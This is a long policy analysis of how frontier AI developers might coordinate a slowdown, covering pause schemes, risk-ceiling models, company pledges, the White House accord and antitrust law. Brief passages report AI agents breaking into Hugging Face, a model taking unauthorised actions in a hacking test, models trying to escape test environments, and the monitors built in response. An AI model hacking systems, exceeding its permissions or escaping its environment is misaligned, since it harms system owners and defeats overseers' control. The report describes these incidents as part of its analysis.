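5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Under the scheme, when a company reports a dangerous capability in its own model, its rivals stop as well. This removes the main reason to hide such a result, which is that the company would fall behind. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority.

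| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or an outside body | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The same auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor |
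| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They considered the voluntary version the weakest, because a single developer who stayed out could cause severe harm. The shared auditor seemed to them a good compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, partly because an intermediary might reduce the antitrust risk of rivals agreeing to stop. They wanted a legal requirement eventually.

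The scheme depends on the quality of its tests. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be to start a pause, how safe a model must be to end one, and which models count as "similar". In 2023 they knew of no standard tests for the ability to exploit software flaws, although OpenAI had asked outside experts to probe GPT-4 for it. With only the tests available then, M might have passed and nobody would have paused. Such tests now exist, but a scheme of this kind will always miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

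Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Developers can train models to do well on known tests without making them safer, so Alaga and Schuett suggested secret questions and long tests with human participants. And the released model may differ from the one the auditor tested, as happened with GPT-4.

A company that is behind might also raise a false alarm to trigger a pause and catch up, and a leader might do so to hold back its competitors. If companies kept improving their methods during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ended. Alaga and Schuett thought China was unlikely to catch up during a pause, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason no longer holds, now that estimates put Chinese models only months behind.

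### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. The project admits this is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Unlike the other rules, a limit on risk rewards companies for making their models safer. But the project warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

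A government worried about a rival also wants a deadline, to limit how far the slowdown can delay its companies. Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asked in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a government can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline. In his model, a company divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Danger comes from running a powerful model and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers, but nobody knows how quickly.

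Gan's worked example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is about 5% a month for three companies combined, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so its danger would have to be halved 5.8 times. If the company put all its compute into safety research, and that research were as productive as Gan's reference case assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. The company has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the reference case (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can both keep the model under the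 ceiling and finish within 30 months.

That calculation leaves no compute for building the models, so Gan also looked for a plan a company could carry out. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the capabilities research that once took half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the reference case. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. For productivity between 57% and 69%, Gan could neither find a plan that works nor rule one out.

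Choosing another kind of limit doesn't remove this uncertainty. A government that fixes how companies divide their compute knows how long the delay will be but not how much safer the result is. If safety research achieved nothing, compute shares like those of the AI Futures Project would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. A lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points. Under a ceiling, the length of the delay is uncertain instead. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as in the reference case, 25 if it is half as productive and 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

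The 75% figure and the 18 months are judgements taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. Replacing the 75% with a lower figure does not change the 57% and 69% results, provided that the ceiling falls in proportion. A more important assumption is that lessons from early models fully protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, even the reference level of productivity would not be enough for the plan. The model also assumes that companies obey and that assessors can measure the danger, though nobody has shown that they can. A monthly ceiling is also a weak guarantee over a long period. A company that stayed just under this one for 30 months would be part of an industry with a 77% chance of catastrophe.

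The timing of a slowdown matters if a rival does not slow down too. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when models are most dangerous and also most useful for safety work. But in an example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a risk ceiling or a lag on research models lowers the leading country's own risk while raising the world's, because the leader slows just when AI is very capable and a racing rival can catch up. Fixed compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

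### One danger or general capability

An agreement can be narrow, covering a single danger such as biological weapons or cyber incidents, or broad, covering general capability. Rivals have found narrow cooperation easier. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither arrangement requires anyone to build less capable models.

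Parties to a narrow agreement give up little by keeping it. A company that blocks help with biological weapons can still sell nearly everything else its model does, and no government gains from an epidemic it cannot control. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the reward for cheating is small. Success is also easier to define, because experts can say what help a weapon-maker would need.

Such an agreement reduces a real danger but does little to slow the race to develop AI. If it covers only biology, M passes and its developer carries on. If it also covers hacking, the developer must add safeguards that stop M from attacking networks, but once those work it can go back to using M to build the next model.

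A broad agreement would cover M whatever its skills. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring general capability with a combined score from many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some of the tests kept private. But a combined score cannot distinguish dangerous from harmless progress, so a model that had only become better at translation would also move closer to the limit. A broad limit therefore gives up more benefits, which strengthens the temptation to cheat. Hyperdimensional raises the concern that alarm about self-improving AI will lead to bans on progress in biomedicine and to policies that ignore economic growth and national security.

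A limit on automated AI research lies between the two. It leaves companies free to sell models for medicine or translation but slows their use of AI to build better AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of checking them. Unlike a ban on helping to make biological weapons, this limit would require each side to give up something that would help it win. Biology and cyber incidents are therefore easier places to start, but progress there is weak evidence that the same parties would accept a limit on automated AI research.

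## Reaching an agreement between companies

Once companies decide what to limit, they need a way to make promises to one another. The promises AI companies have made or proposed differ in how much each company gives up and who can tell whether it has kept them. The table orders them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What a company promises | Nearest example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | To follow safety rules that it wrote and can rewrite | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
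| Information sharing | To tell rivals about dangers it finds | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Conditional commitment | To hold back if enough rivals do the same | Anthropic's pledge of June 2026 |
| Joint standard | To meet the same safety requirements as its rivals | The White House accord |
| Joint limit on pace | To stay under a common limit on progress | None |

### Promises a company makes alone

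Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for some time the strongest unilateral promise by a frontier developer. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would help nobody if competitors continued.

The new version still requires Anthropic to delay, but only if it is ahead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the company finds its best model dangerous, expects the next one to be worse and has a two-month lead. The policy would then require Anthropic to delay development and deployment.

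Tying Anthropic's duty to a lead makes sense for the company, but the duty would lapse when the race is close. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, that is when disaster is most likely. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by the British AI Security Institute.

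The companies used the time to build new controls. OpenAI's monitoring tools now alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a scanner that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and calls in a person.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place, at least when its main rival is stopping too. The companies were reacting to failures, and each chose the length and terms of its own pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted pacing that was predictable and verifiable across all the frontier developers, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

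OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next slowdown, which did not follow an incident. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore put off pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, for six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

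Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal.

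*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Separately, Anthropic held back the general release of some new models until it had better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out.

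The newsletter Tech Trenches found an earlier mention of the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which told investors that the company was delaying a pretraining run "for more than a month". Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the newsletter accepted that something had changed. It also pointed out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

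The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such a delay would gain, using its AI takeoff model, which simulates AI doing more and more of the research that produces better AI. Lifland and his colleagues ran the simulation under many different assumptions, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while all other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though the researchers thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

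Postponing the run by six weeks causes a lasting delay of about two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the wait, because the simulated company keeps improving its methods and starts the run with better ones than it would have had in November. The project estimated longer delays from waiting periods before a company uses a new model for AI research, assuming that the company waits with every new model, not just once.

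| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using their best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

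These figures come from one model with very uncertain inputs, and the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The figures also measure only when dangerous AI arrives, so they leave out the safety work that the reassigned staff do before then, which may be worth more than the two or three days. Still, a company that delays one stage of training while the rest of its research continues does not slow down much, and neither does a rival that does exactly the same.

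### Sharing information and Project Glasswing

Rival companies can share what they know about dangers without slowing their own development. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

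A company loses little by telling a rival about a new way to bypass its safeguards, since the rival probably has the same weakness. But to slow down safely, a company would most need to know how far ahead its rivals are and what they are about to train. Companies guard that information most closely, and sharing it with competitors would raise the legal problems that Amodei wants the government to remove.

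Project Glasswing shows how far companies can cooperate in one domain, cybersecurity. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, together with Claude Mythos, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking skill. The company gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers with a similar model found them. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models.

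The partners had good reason to join because they got an early look at the flaws in their own products. Since the same software is widely used, each repair also protected people outside the project. Anthropic temporarily gave up some sales. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

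The four-month wait was a real sacrifice, and much longer than the later training delay. But Anthropic decided on it alone, and no partner promised to hold back its own models. The project gave defenders time but left the companies free to train models that were better at hacking. Control of the model was also weaker than the plan required. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

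### Promises that depend on what others do

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair, but conditional commitments can be better if the parties choose the condition well.

In the trust game between developers A and B, suppose A can see what B is doing and promises to pace as long as B does. A then gets 3 if B paces and 1 if B races. If A races regardless, it gets 2 if B paces and 1 if B races. The promise is therefore at least as good for A in both cases, however little A trusts B.

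If both developers make this promise and each immediately sees what the other does, the promise works even in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 4. Neither can race alone for long, because the other would immediately race too and both would get 1. This depends on quick detection, because a developer that can race unnoticed for long enough does better by cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

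When more than two developers are involved, they also have to choose how many must sign before the promise binds anyone. Suppose there are five, and each is 80% likely to sign, independently of the others. If the promise requires all five, it takes effect about 33% of the time. If it requires at least four, it takes effect about 74% of the time, but four developers may then be holding back while the fifth races.

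Anthropic's June pledge was of the first kind, which gives the least careful company a veto. Requiring agreement from four of five companies would help only if the four could tolerate the fifth racing, or if a government could make it comply. If the fifth is one of the strongest, the other four probably won't tolerate its staying out.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed to build up to an agreement in three steps:

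1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can confirm whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

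He did not insist on this order and expected some steps to be much harder than others. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. The plan starts with a way to check promises and leaves the promise about pace until later. That is sensible if the main obstacle is mistrust, because companies that can see one another's conduct can make credible conditional commitments. It would do less to restrain a company that would race even if it trusted the others.

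Within two days, Dario Amodei's rivals had replied to his call to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted that he did not say what Amodei was right about. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out that Musk also has a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic, a major customer for his data centres.

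Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct", though the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He pointed to his own July proposal rather than offering to admit evaluators. According to Infobae, the proposal calls for the United States to create a federally supervised, industry-funded standards body for frontier AI, much like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

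Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological risk, resistance to jailbreaks and signs of deception. The body would renew the tests every quarter. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later developers would need to take part to sell a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if it judged one necessary.

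The four company heads who had publicly agreed to slow down had agreed on very little else. Amodei wanted a monitor inside each company, while Hassabis wanted an outside monitor backed by the government. The two proposals are compatible, but Hassabis also specified who could call for a slowdown. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had made commitments, and these were to give evaluators access, not to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz praised both commitments in his newsletter, thezvi, but reported that neither company had since given evaluators the full access it promised.

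### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the largest American developers signed a common document. The White House had been talking to them for some time. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and others in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, and that smaller developers objected to the secrecy.

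The accord of 29 September is public. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) printed most of its wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
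4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Companies in other industries would recognise this arrangement, in which staff run the controls, other staff check them, and outsiders and the board check again. It addresses a weakness in the AI industry, where developers have done most of the testing of their own models. If a company took the third layer seriously, an outsider would learn of a failure like the July break-in without relying on the company to report it.

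The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they set a common standard, audits may differ widely in depth, with one company's auditor spending months inside the company and another's only reading a report.

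Five of the six signatories build frontier models, and the sixth, NVIDIA, mainly sells the chips that the others train on. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the computing power for AI and also develop models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Several companies that did not sign could therefore release a similarly capable model to the public under weaker controls.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. The developer of the imagined model M, which can break into well-defended networks and is already helping to build its successor, could comply fully by monitoring M, letting an auditor see the monitoring and reporting to its board. It could still train the next model as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

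That summary is a little harsh, since the accord at least requires outside assessors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed it as a significant step because the leaders of every major American developer had made the same commitment. He has a point about the number of signatories, since xAI and Meta both signed after offering less than Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in September. But the accord requires no major sacrifices, which probably explains why all six companies could agree on it within weeks of a public argument about slowing down.

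### Proposals for a common limit

No group of developers has agreed on a limit to how fast their models improve. The most detailed proposal from inside a company came from OpenAI on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced the training delay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. A developer would have to show that it had dealt with the risks at one level before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people could follow what the model was doing, according to UA.News. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to say the same.

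OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a common level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

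Developers can calculate perplexity for any model without having to design a test for each danger. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple limit, under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and found three main problems.

A developer could cheat by making a very capable model score badly on perplexity. For example, it could train the model never to write the letter Z. The model would then assign Z zero probability, and a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from honest changes in training methods.

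Companies would also keep finding better training methods, so capabilities could jump when the limit ended, as they could after a pause. A limit on pretraining would leave later stages of training unrestricted. Larsen and colleagues thought that further training might already be enough to turn current models into AI that fully automates AI research.

They still favoured the proposal, since even a temporary limit would gain time and the parties could tighten the rules as they learned. They also wanted it to cover new training methods and to have a neutral third party judge compliance, which Pachocki had not named. OpenAI's statement also did not specify the consequences for a developer that broke the limit. This matters most for the companies that would have to go first, because until somebody settles the consequences, each can agree in principle and wait for the others.

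### Racing to the top

Amodei justifies acting alone with the idea of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices to win recruits. In his November essay, he also expected that other developers would adopt published safety techniques and that detailed risk reports would help the public oversee the industry. He insisted that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

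Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within a day, and the accord called for some form of outside assessment of all six signatories. But the July break-in gave OpenAI and the White House their own reasons to want better checks, so it is difficult to say how much of this Anthropic caused. The practices that spread were also the less demanding ones. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining, OpenAI responded with a statement that, as Tech Trenches pointed out, set no threshold or timeline.

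Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capability. He argued that it stays at the front on capability so that it can lead on safety most effectively, and that its rivals respond by speeding up on both. He considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks their wider use isn't worth a faster race. He added that a company in second place can still set an example.

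Amodei accepts part of this, including that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not the leader. They disagree about how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much slower everyone else would then go. Neither has measured either effect. In the one relevant case, Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and three months after the wait ended Altman was copying its promise on evaluators. But Anthropic was still one of the two strongest developers then, so the case does not show how much influence it would have if it were well behind.

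Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put numbers on the argument for staying in the race. If a company believes that things have about an 80% chance of going well with it building advanced AI quickly, and about 60% with someone else doing so, then stopping alone is the worse choice, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. A company in that position would sincerely ask for a slowdown that covers everyone but refuse to slow down alone, which looks much like Anthropic's public position.

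The calculation depends on the accuracy of its two figures. If Anthropic's departure would slow the whole field because its rivals would feel less pressure, the 60% is too low and the gap is smaller. Anthropic is also a poor judge of how much safer it is than its competitors. OpenAI's leaders could make the same calculation with the names reversed, and if both companies believe their own version, each will keep racing because it thinks the other is more dangerous.

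## Keeping cooperation within competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists to prevent companies from agreeing with one another to hold back. If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread goes up, and a judge won't accept the bakers' reasons. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly has much the same form, even if they want to prevent a disaster.

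### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business deals, so the Supreme Court limits it to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable. A company that decides entirely on its own to slow AI development does not break section 1.

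Courts condemn some agreements between competitors per se, without considering any justification, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects. If the plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants can respond that it also helped competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

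A slowdown limits how good a model is and how soon it arrives, not how many people can use it. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its analysis of pacing agreements, concluded that a court could still call this a limit on output, because an agreement can restrict the quality or pace of production as well as the quantity. It added that wording matters, since a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

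Courts sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, and they make allowances for industries that cannot offer their product without some agreement between rivals. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play without common rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers could argue that their industry is also unfamiliar, but they can hardly claim that offering a chatbot requires rivals to agree to slow down.

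Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thought a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. But under the rule of reason, courts mainly consider benefits to competition, and protecting third parties from an engineered epidemic is not one of them. Developers could more easily argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, but that argument wouldn't justify slower progress.

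### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

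Price-fixing cases usually concern secret deals, but these plaintiffs say the companies made theirs in public (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They treat Amodei's call for industry-wide coordination as the offer, and the approving replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. They also allege private dealings, including a working group of company representatives that had met since July. They say OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks. They also cite the July employee statement, because senior staff signed it and it mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

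The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, which CBS News quotes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

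The alleged harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so they overpay if the improvements slow down and the price stays the same. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a jury decides that the slower product would have sold for $18 in a competitive market, the overcharge is $24 a year, or $72 once the court triples the damages. For ten million subscribers, the total would be $720 million a year, and a court can hold any one of the companies responsible for the whole amount.

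Proving an agreement will be hard. The law firm Duane Morris quotes a 2015 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that a company may raise its price in the hope that rivals will follow, as long as it has not communicated with them about doing so. The heads of the AI companies did communicate, and did so publicly. The Supreme Court has also allowed judges to infer an agreement when rivals knowingly join a common plan, as film distributors did in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939).

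But it is unclear what the companies agreed to do. Amodei and Altman committed to embedded evaluators, which do not limit anyone's output, and Musk wrote only three words. Nobody named a rate of progress or a date, and Anthropic released a stronger model ten days later. The plaintiffs' use of the July statement is also weak because the statement asked the government to act, and American courts generally protect companies that petition the government, even when the result would restrict competition.

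Harm is harder still to prove. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not appeared yet, since development takes months, but argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they plan to release products. To win damages, they would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, even though METR judges that Anthropic's progress has sped up. They can point to Anthropic's six-week training delay as a real slowdown, but Anthropic presented it as its own decision and OpenAI did not match it.

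The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate. In early October, the court's calendar listed the first case conference for 23 December. The court has not approved the four plaintiffs as representatives of other subscribers.

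On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers much more than agreements between rivals. If the non-profits won, the companies could all stop without an antitrust problem, because obeying a court order is not a conspiracy.

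### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reviews the ways AI developers might work together. Its analysis supports a rough ranking of these arrangements by legal risk.

| Form of cooperation | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods, or testing one another's public models | Low | It is joint research and leaves each company's products alone |
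| Telling rivals about dangerous incidents | Low | Reports can leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | Large companies could choose standards that smaller rivals cannot meet |
| Giving rivals access to unreleased models | Moderate | A rival can work out what is coming and when |
| Promising a shared auditor to pause when it reports a danger | High | One company's failed test holds back another company's product |
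| Agreeing with rivals to pause, to cap capability or to fix release dates | Very high | It limits output directly |

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried the safest of these forms of cooperation. In 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thought testing only public models limited what the companies could learn, but it also kept the legal risk down.

The shared auditor is one of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. It is easier to defend under competition law than a contract between rivals, because each company signs only with the auditor and the tests leave little room for discretion. But competitors who each sign the same contract with a middleman can still end up in an illegal agreement with one another. Felstead saw a risk because one company's failed test would hold back the other companies' products, much as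 a joint limit on output would.

A pause only works if companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks it. Felstead pointed out that these same features would prove an illegal agreement in court. The problem is clearest with conditional commitments. If Anthropic promises to slow down provided that OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises the same, a lawyer would call that an offer and an acceptance. The September exchange is vague, which makes it a weak basis for either a slowdown or a lawsuit.

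Holland & Knight noted that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, evaluators help because each firm learns about the other's progress before release, and rivals should not exchange such information. An evaluator could reduce the risk of sharing it by reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit, without saying how close it was or what it was building.

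Commitments that developers have already made can also raise competition-law problems. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would require the rival's consent, and Felstead thought the resulting deal might count as an agreement to restrict output.

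### Ways to make cooperation lawful

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, already protects some joint work. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the research ventures it covers. Companies that notify the government of their venture face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, which would cut the $720 million in the example above to $240 million. If they win, they may recover their legal fees. Joint work on testing methods would probably qualify.

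The act probably would not cover a joint pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products and agreements that divide up markets. Its protection from outright condemnation also applies only to companies that have signed a contract, so an informal arrangement would get less help. Felstead suggested adding a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger, follow a transparent process, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

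The antitrust agencies could instead say in advance what cooperation they will tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), one reason they gave was that the guidelines no longer reflected decades of court decisions. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

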